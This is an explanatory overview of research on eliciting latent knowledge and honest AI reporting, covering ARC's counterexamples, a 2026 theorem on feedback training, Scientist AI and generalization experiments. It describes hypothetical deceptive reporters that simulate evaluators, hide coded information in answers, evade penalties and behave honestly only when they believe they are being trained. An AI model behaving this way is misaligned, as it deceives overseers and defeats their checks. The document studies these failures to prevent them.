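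The builder can also penalize reporters for depending on later parts of the predictor's computation. The simulator depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. For example, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera and take the diamond, and the screen might rip some time later. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because what people will believe isn't clear until then.

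The breaker responds by describing a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief might still not take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore stop earlier than an honest one. If that shortcut ever saves time on the training scenes, the penalty favors the reporter that uses it.

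In another proposal, the builder penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. This should favor a direct translator, which depends on the details of one predictor, over a simulator, which would work with any predictor that outputs video in the same format. However, a simulator can escape the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsensical answers if they don't match those of the original predictor.

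The last penalty is for answers that fit together badly across many scenes. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief, and that plans which repeatedly access one location in memory have a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond looks safe. The predictor has learned this connection, but people who see the memory being accessed put the chance of tampering at only 1%. Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time, and when it does, a person thinks a successful defence and tampering are equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time and both together less than 1% of the time, although unrelated events this frequent would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events.

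An evaluator who knew to look for this pattern could penalize it, but a bad reporter could adjust its answers in advance to remove the pattern. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They also argued that cheating would take little computation, but called this argument "very far from watertight".

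### The prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for better proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave prizes to proposals that it judged to have dealt with the counterexamples listed up to that point. The winning proposals did not necessarily work, and ARC published new counterexamples to the main families of entries. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

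One group of entries started from two cases with the same video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. So the developers might reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. Suppose that people who watched the video would think the diamond 90% likely to be safe. The reporter uses a seed computed from the predictor's activations to answer "stolen" in a tenth of such cases. In training scenes, where people are certain, it always gives their answer and is not penalized. Its answers vary with the activations, which is what the developers wanted to reward. But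 in 100 cases with the same video, it would report about 10 thefts whether the diamond was safe in all of them or thieves had taken it behind a photograph in all of them.

Many prizewinners tried instead to reward useful variation, by testing whether a second AI system could use the reporter's answers for some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. This gives the reporter an incentive to hide information in its answers. It could do so through its choice of words or, if the developers prevent that, through its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The second system could use this code even if the answers were false.

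Another winning idea was to penalize sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The thief does almost the same thing on the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center objected that the predictor might store its description of the world as something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely alter the predictor's state but greatly alter what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would change suddenly too.

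Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough for direct translation to be easiest, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that starts modelling the world in a new way partway through training, as if it had modelled only gliders and then began to model cells. The honest reporter would then need a second method of translation, and it might be easier to add a simulator for that part.

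### Does the worst case matter?

These counterexamples describe reporters that training could produce, but they are not evidence about how often it does. Real networks are unlikely to be tidy Bayesian networks with trillions of variables, and gradient descent may favour honest reporting for reasons the game leaves out. A method that produced honest reporters in 19 out of 20 realistic cases would be very valuable, yet the breaker could eliminate it with the twentieth. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people who are optimistic about AI safety often expect the simple method to work in practice and the mismatch of concepts never to become a serious problem.

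They gave several reasons for working on the worst case anyway. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after that changes, with little warning and little time to replace it. Working on paper, researchers can test many ideas in the time one experiment takes, and can study problems that the models of the day are too weak to show. They also thought it would be strange for a method to work on messy real systems but fail on something as simple as a Bayesian network, and that messiness would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

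The first of these reasons seems the strongest, because an evaluation simulator would answer every known question correctly, so testing it on those questions would not reveal the failure. Experiments are still needed to determine how likely the failure is.

The same authors were less strict about emergencies. Given a powerful system and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where people would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating people. The method would stop working if training had rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

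### What ARC has done since

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The problem is still unsolved, and ARC has changed its approach.

By late 2022, the main hope of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was mechanistic anomaly detection, which would avoid translating the predictor's concepts. In ordinary scenes, the camera shows a diamond because light from the diamond reaches the lens. If an algorithm could identify that mechanism inside the predictor, it could raise an alarm whenever a predicted image of a diamond came about in some other way. ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody has managed to turn this approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

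The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on estimating how a network will behave from its internal structure instead of from a sample of its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by watching only for the catastrophe would take about 10^18 trials, but somebody who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply them to get 10^−18.

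These estimates must never assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-digit strings of zeros and ones, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Somebody tries 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary sampling estimate of the average would be 1, but ARC's kind of estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, unless something in the network's structure explained why the other inputs should also give 1. An evaluator who applied the same rule to a system that seemed truthful would give it credit only for the answers already checked, until the evaluator understood why those answers were right.

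So far the results are for systems much simpler than a chatbot. One of the best is a method for estimating the average output of a basic kind of neural network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center reports that this method is more efficient than sampling. Researchers still lack a good way to describe the structure that training adds.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He presents the work as a backup because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will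 break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If the work succeeded, someone who knew why a model's answers were right in training could predict when they would stop being right. For example, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

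## A 2026 theorem on training by feedback

ARC's builder and breaker examined one training method at a time. Friedl and colleagues instead defined the problem formally, which let them prove results about many methods at once. Their main result is that feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The proof is short, so the result's importance depends mostly on its assumptions.

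### The weather reporter as a diagram

The definition uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks, like those in the vault example, with two kinds of variable added. Decisions represent choices, and utilities represent the scores those choices earn. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker can see the variable it comes from.

In the diagram for the AI weather reporter, M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from these, and from the question Q, to the system's answer D. Sunshine, Y, influences each measurement, so it has an arrow to each. The utility U is 1 if the question is about a measurement and the answer matches it, and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to D, because the reports don't include sunshine, and none runs from Y to U, because the developers can't see it.

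A variable is observable to a decision-maker if it has an arrow into their decision, and latent otherwise. The facts that "latent knowledge" refers to are latent to the people asking, whether or not the AI system observes them.

The diagram represents a change in circumstances as new probabilities for some of the variables. For example, the temperature might average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C in the training reports, and 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C in reports from a hotter country. A policy is a rule for answering in one set of circumstances, and an agent assigns a policy to every possible set. A robustly capable agent always assigns the policy with the highest expected utility, though no real system adapts this well to every change. If the developers mark answers against a second weather station, and such an agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed, it stops repeating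 the gauge's reading.

### When honest answers are also true

Let B stand for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world, and o for what the agent observes. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y, and honest if B(Y = y | o) ≥ B(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how the two can differ. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, his call is honest but false, because nobody with that information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, so he has all the information he needs, but his model of where it comes from is wrong. He believes the linesmen have taken bribes, so he disallows a good goal.

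Theorem 4.1 excludes both cases. If whatever the agent observes determines the answer, so that P(Y = y | o) = 1 for exactly one y, where P denotes the true probabilities, then above some level of capability the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that an agent can only do well across many circumstances if it has learned how its environment works. If the agent's expected score is always within δ of the best possible score, its probabilities are off by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. The correct answer has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the agent therefore gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other. With C = 20 and δ = 0.02, for example,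 that probability is at least 60%.

These conditions are hard to meet. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed don't determine whether the sun was shining, so the theorem doesn't cover the paper's own question about sunshine. The theorem also assumes that an answer affects only the score, which is false if people use the answers to choose plans.

A simpler argument, which applies more widely, is that an agent that earns a point for each true answer maximizes its expected score by giving the answer it considers most probable. Correct marking therefore rewards honesty even when the agent is unsure, but developers can mark correctly only where they know the answers.

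### Two goals with the same score

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system remains competent in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its developers scored in training. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the system is no longer competent.

Let U be the developers' score and V some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if the same policies maximize U and V in all the training circumstances. V diverges substantially from U if there are other circumstances in which every policy that maximizes V scores very badly on U. By Lemma 1, if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, and might produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training circumstances, then it might produce one that pursues V elsewhere.

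To prove this, Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that maximizes V everywhere. Its policies also maximize U in training, so training might produce it. But it does very badly, as measured by U, in circumstances where U and V diverge.

Sometimes training does include situations where the two goals differ, but too few to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimize its largest regret, where regret is the gap between its score in a situation and the best possible score. Suppose that the goals differ in one training situation in 1,000 and that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that maximizes the average may never correct it. But its regret in that one situation can be as large as 1, so the proposed method finds such situations and trains the policy on them. The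 method showed promise in the paper's experiments.

The remedy works less well for questions whose answers the evaluator does not know, because developers would have to measure regret with the evaluator's own scores. Wherever the evaluator is wrong, an evaluation simulator gets a full score, so its measured regret is zero and the search would miss the situations it is meant to find.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

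For their results about honesty, Friedl and colleagues add a variable E to the diagram, which represents the answer that the evaluator considers correct. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, for some training question, the most probable value of E given what the agent observes differs from the most probable value of Y. According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. This follows because the score depends on matching E, so the best answer is the most probable value of E, which for that question differs from what the agent considers most likely to be true.

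Suppose the sun shines on 70% of cold, dry days, but the weather reporter's developers associate cold with cloud and mark "overcast" as correct on 90% of those days. The honest answer, "sunny", then earns an average of 0.1 points, while "overcast" earns 0.9. Random mistakes do less harm. If the developers knew the truth but recorded the opposite on a random 10% of days, they would mark "sunny" as correct on 66% of cold, dry days (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%), and the honest answer would still score best.

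The theorem shows only that such an agent gives at least one dishonest answer. The agent still answers honestly whenever the evaluator's likely verdict is also the likely truth.

### When the evaluator makes none

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

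In the paper's example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 training snippets work and the other 400 have faults that the engineer can see, so every label is correct. The developers then use the system on 100 snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer, who would label them all as working. Suppose also that the system can detect every fault.

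| Policy | Agrees with the engineer on 1,000 training snippets | Gives the true answer on 100 subtly faulty snippets | Agrees with the engineer on the same 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report whether the code is correct | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Predict the engineer's label | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

The proof treats the two policies as two goals, one rewarding the answer most likely to be true and the other rewarding agreement with E. When the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers maximize both goals, so training does not distinguish between them. The goals favor different answers on the subtly faulty snippets, and the rest of the proof follows from Lemma 1. More training snippets of the same kind would only add the same amount to both totals in the first column. If the developers added subtly faulty snippets with the engineer's labels, those labels would be learnable mistakes, and Theorem 5.1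 would apply.

The word "may" matters here because the theorem gives no odds. It is compatible with a training method that produces an honest system 99 times out of 100. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the AI in the same situation would decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin", but the theorem does not imply the even odds that a coin suggests.

### Is training indifferent?

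Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The last step of the theorem follows almost immediately from this definition, because a method that might produce any agent with a perfect score might produce the simulator. The more substantial point is that the simulator has a perfect score however much correct feedback the developers give.

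The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem, describing the result as a limit on every feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. A method can use only a system's answers and still produce some kinds of program much more often than others that fit the answers equally well. Researchers call this tendency the method's inductive bias, and every practical method has one. The obvious reply to the theorem is therefore that real training does not treat these programs equally and may well favour honesty.

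According to a summary posted below Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, one reason to expect this is that "answer as well as you can" seems a much simpler way to be right than predicting what a person would say.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, also from 2021, Christiano gives a further reason. He imagines a model that has learned to predict English and French text, and developers who want to ask it about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and definitions but not about tone, so for tone they only reward answers that sound plausible. The model might find it easier to learn the single rule of telling the truth about all three than to tell the truth about grammar and definitions but bluff about tone.

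Christiano had doubts about his own example, because the text that such a model has already learned from contains many honest answers to questions about French but few convincing bluffs. For questions that no human can answer, the text contains no honest answers to build on. He gave about even odds to a strong positive result in such an experiment, but still believed that systems that tell people what they want to hear would eventually become a severe problem.

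An earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, uses invented numbers to illustrate Christiano's argument that a simulator can be the shorter program. Suppose each extra bit of length halves the chance that training finds a program. The honest system and the simulator both need a model of the world, which takes a trillion bits. The honest system needs another 10,000 bits for translation, while the simulator needs only 1,000 to find where a person's answer appears in the model. Training therefore favours the simulator by 2^9,000 to 1.

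The post proposes to remove this advantage by learning both kinds of answer together. Training would first settle the translation, the simulator and the half of the world model that doesn't cover how people answer questions. It would then fill in the other half, keeping only versions whose predicted human answers match the honest ones on the training questions. If one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people passes this test, the test determines 10,000 bits that training would otherwise have to find. Training then has to find a trillion plus 1,000 bits for the combined system, the same as for the simulator alone.

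This only makes the odds even, so to make honesty more likely, developers would add questions that people get wrong when answering in the ordinary way but that a more careful process gets right. Christiano called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic", and in his next post he wrote that he didn't think the method had succeeded.

Enough predictable labelling mistakes would outweigh a bias toward honesty. Suppose training favours the honest system by 1,000 bits, and both systems allow a 1% chance that any given label will differ from their prediction. Each mistake that the simulator predicts and the honest system does not is 99 times more probable under the simulator, which reduces the honest system's advantage by about 6.6 bits. About 150 such mistakes would eliminate that advantage. ARC's argument that a few errors would not matter is therefore compatible with Theorem 5.1, where the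 agent does whatever scores best and a single learnable mistake is enough to favour the simulator.

How developers mark answers can also affect the bias. There are usually many ways to word a correct answer, so a system that has to match a person's exact words needs to predict that person. Christiano suggested comparing pairs of answers and penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse.

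None of this shows whether a particular training method is more likely to produce honest or dishonest systems. The definition of indifference depends on what the developers know, so a method that always produced honest systems would count as indifferent until they had good reason to believe it did. Testing on questions with known answers can't provide that reason alone, because both systems answer them correctly.

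### Internal evidence and shared concepts

The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a system computes its answers. Two agents with identical answers in training may compute them differently, and a method that rewards one kind of computation over another would then treat the agents differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing such feedback through interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal workings. ARC's penalties on the reporter were an early attempt at this. Developers would still need evidence that their method detects honesty itself, and they can most easily collect that evidence on questions whose answers they know.

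It also allows for an evaluator that would never make a mistake under any circumstances. For example, if the evaluator is a program that correctly checks mathematical proofs, a simulator of it would accept exactly the valid proofs. This helps only with questions for which such an evaluator exists.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes the mismatch of concepts that worried ARC, and restoring it would make the problem harder. In another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a simulator needs only the system's model of the world and the human model, while an honest translation also needs a map between them, so the simulator may again be simpler.

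Even a good translation can lose information. If the system's model includes bacteria and the people asking have no such concept, the system can tell them that Alice is coughing but not why. Christiano tentatively concluded that this need not defeat the approach, because an event people can't understand is a problem only if it has consequences they can understand. But without shared variables, it is unclear what honesty means, because the system has no most probable answer to report when a question refers to nothing in its model.

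### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the non-profit LawZero, has proposed Scientist AI, an attempt to bias training toward truth from the start. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

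Under the proposal, developers write measurements, the results of running programs and proven theorems into the training data as facts. They record everything else as something somebody said, so "Red is the best color" becomes a fact about the person who wrote it. The Predictor learns by explaining these records. Whenever somebody claimed X, training makes the Predictor consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what people say about it.

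The developers must also never select a Predictor based on the effects of its answers. LawZero compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. The Predictor may forecast what would happen if it gave a particular answer, but training doesn't reward it for making anything happen. A surrounding program uses these forecasts as a guardrail. If someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would cause harm, the program withholds the answer.

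Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, citing a 2025 account of it. Nobody marks the Predictor's answers to unknown questions, but the underlying ambiguity doesn't require a human marker. If nobody has verified X, the training data contains only what people said about it. A Predictor could then use "X is true" to mean either that X is true or that well-informed people would accept X. If both meanings explain the records equally well, the data cannot distinguish between them.

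In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply, in effect, that training will favor explanations in terms of facts. They expect these explanations to be shorter, because a single fact can explain what many people said in many places. They have not proved this and present it as an assumption that needs testing. Ward is an author of both papers.

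Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a partial solution, a system that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that with enough data and computation, people could trust its confident answers, though it might still answer "unknown" when it has learned the answer. That would be enough for many safety decisions, because an operator can refuse any action that the system doesn't confidently call safe. For uncertain events, the operator would ask whether the probability of harm lies in a certain range, such as 0.9 to 0.95, because a claim about a range is either true or false given the evidence. When a listener asked what might be difficult, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the system's statements would drift. If "X is true" came to mean "people would accept X", its confident answers would no longer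 be trustworthy.

The 2026 paper also includes a safety theorem. Among Predictors that fit the data equally well, let R be the largest share that are dangerous, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

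The argument that R is small assumes that the harm requires many coordinated false answers. In his talk, Bengio compared producing such answers by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. This comparison is much less reassuring about evaluation simulators, because a simulator may give thousands of false answers that all come from one short rule, which training could find without choosing each answer separately. The theorem allows for this through C, which Bengio and colleagues argue is small but do not calculate for a real system. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, and they acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it cannot express as statements.

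Testing the proposal at full scale would cost billions of dollars, because it would require a Predictor as large as the leading models. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when Bengio gave an interview to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in April 2026.

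## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

The theorem does not establish how often training on correct answers produces an honest system, but experiments can give some idea. Researchers take easy and hard questions with known answers, train a model on only the easy ones, and count how many of the hard ones it gets right. If it does well, they call the result easy-to-hard generalization.

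Christiano proposed experiments like this in 2021, using his example of questions about French sentences. He drew a grid with columns for grammar, definitions and tone. The rows record whether the model uses the knowledge to predict text, whether its answers sound plausible, and whether they are accurate. Developers who can't judge tone can train the model on every cell except the accuracy of its answers about tone. Bilingual speakers, who can judge tone, then check whether those answers are accurate without that training.

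The columns could also be levels of difficulty. Developers might train a translator on sentences at a first- to eighth-grade reading level and test it on college-level ones. Christiano wanted only three to five columns, although models usually generalize better from a large number of varied examples. In the case he cared about, the columns would be questions people can answer quickly, ones that take careful thought, ones where careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis would catch, and ones people never get right. Developers can train on at most the first three columns, and then have to trust the model on the fourth.

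He did not expect models of GPT-3's generation to simulate their evaluators, so he thought a bad result would probably have a more ordinary cause. A good result would leave simulation as the main reason to be pessimistic about more capable models.

### Ordinary instructions and common misconceptions

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran 69 tests in which the training questions differed from the test questions. They turned LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, into reward models that compare two responses to an instruction and pick the one that follows it better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To estimate what the model was capable of, they also trained versions of it on up to 650 examples of the kind used in the test.

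In the first tests, a reward model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, reached 75% on much harder ones. But in most of these tests, the better response also looked more like ordinary internet writing. Clymer and colleagues therefore built other tests to separate following instructions from behaviour that usually goes with it, such as giving the answer a typical person would give.

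| Trained to judge | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained on the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | common misconceptions, from TruthfulQA | 59% | 94% |
| Python programs | science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| mathematics | instructions that offer a reward for disobeying them | 46% | 92% |
| visual puzzles | trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
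| visual puzzles | questions that tempt a model to go along with the user | 94% | 97% |

Training on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions did not help much with misconceptions either. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 64%. The gap between that and 94% may be partly an artefact, because a model trained on TruthfulQA can learn to recognise true answers by their wording. The results in the other rows are harder to dismiss as artefacts.

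Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a simple rule that picks whichever response the original LLaMA-30B assigns a higher probability. Across the tests, the reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of pairs and with the correct answer on only 66%. It isn't clear that they had learned the rule, though. If they had, reward models should have repeated the rule's mistakes more often when it had worked well on their training questions, but this pattern was weak.

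These failures illustrate the more general problem that many rules fit the same correct labels. They are not evaluation simulation in ARC's sense, because the training labels were meant to be correct and contained no systematic errors for the model to copy. The failures were often easy to fix. In most of the cases Clymer and colleagues examined, replacing about 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the tested kind completely changed the result. An evaluator who suspects a particular failure can therefore often prevent it by including a few correctly answered examples, but has none to include when the answers are unknown.

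### Ten easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They mainly used Llama-2-70B, a later model from Meta, and four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and general-knowledge trivia. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

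In the simplest version, the researchers put up to ten solved questions in the prompt and then asked a hard one. They compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples, and with no examples. The gain from easy examples over no examples was usually 70% to 100% of the gain from hard ones. On college questions, high-school examples worked as well as college examples.

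Training on easy examples sometimes worked better than training on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes when labelling easy examples. When Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the easy training questions and 20% of the hard ones, the model trained on the easy questions did better on the hard test. These error rates are realistic for specialised subjects.

Because ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to use knowledge it already has, and that this works about equally well for easy and hard questions. They also tried trivially simple prompts in the same format. The model's accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as the format, so the examples did more than show the model how to lay out an answer. The effect weakened as the gap in difficulty between the examples and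 the test questions grew. With eighth-grade science questions as examples, the model recovered 74% of the possible gain on college questions, and with third-grade questions it recovered 57%.

Easy examples can recover a high percentage of the gain from hard examples even when that gain is small. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 53% with easy examples and 54% with hard ones. Easy examples then recover 75% of the gain, but that is only three percentage points out of four.

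### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In both of those designs, the training labels are correct except where the researchers deliberately add errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied what happens when the evaluator gets many answers wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small language model in place of the human evaluator to supervise a much larger one. They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. It then labelled new questions, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do, and called its accuracy the ceiling.

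The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, and a student that did as well as one trained on correct answers would have a PGR of 1.

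The students, all from the GPT-4 family, nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, though the median was about 25% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, as reward models do, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and hardly ever more than 20%.

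Burns and colleagues improved the results on language questions by training the student partly on its own answers. For the largest students, the training target was eventually 25% the supervisor's label and 75% the student's own answer, rounded to true or false. If the supervisor gave a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's answer rounded to true, the target was 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. This raised the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method should help when the student's initial answer is better than the supervisor's, but it also reinforces the student's mistakes. It also used the fact that about half the answers in these datasets were true, and an evaluator may not know this proportion for questions it can't answer.

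Hase and colleagues objected to using the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline for measuring progress, because a strong model may already be better than a weak supervisor before training. Suppose the large model in the example above would have got 72% right with no training. Training on the weak labels then made it worse, but the PGR is still one half. Something like this happened in the chess experiments, where some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without the extra training.

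### Hard for whom?

These experiments disagree partly because they defined "hard" differently. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by what language models get wrong. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing that has the same form as Bradley–Terry: a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

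Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions, and it helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on the next-easiest groups but much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model less accurate. The pattern was similar for seven models from two families, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

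Kordi and colleagues also found that how hard people consider a question corresponds poorly to how hard it is for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in a set of arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 in a set of competition problems. If many of Hase and colleagues' easy questions were hard for models, their training and test sets were closer in difficulty for models than they seemed.

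This can't be the whole explanation, because one of Hase and colleagues' seven measures was based on models' performance and gave similar results. Hase and colleagues also compared two or three broad difficulty levels, while Kordi and colleagues compared ten narrow ones. The starting models differed too. Hase and colleagues used one without instruction training, and Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. Models with that training have less hidden ability for a few easy questions to bring out, so further training can do more harm.

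For oversight, difficulty for people seems the more relevant measure, since it determines which questions an evaluator can label. But training on questions that people find easy doesn't guarantee success on hard ones either. Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

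### Mistakes that a student can copy

The weak-to-strong results also depend on whether the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. If a supervisor marks a random 400 of 1,000 true statements as false, the student cannot predict which ones, so its best guess is "true" every time, which is always correct. If the supervisor instead marks exactly the 400 statements that contain a number as false, the student can learn the pattern and repeat all 400 mistakes.

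In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match every training label by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own opinion had given a PGR of about 0.8 on the original questions, but now gave 0.046.

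This is the most worrying result in the paper, because the main experiments may have made it unusually difficult for students to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of human writing, but little of that training teaches it how a particular small model goes wrong, so it can probably predict its human evaluators' mistakes much more easily. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too optimistic for this reason.

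Even in the main experiments, copying increased as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping at peak accuracy gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because they needed the correct answers to find the peak. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels lost about 10 of those points.

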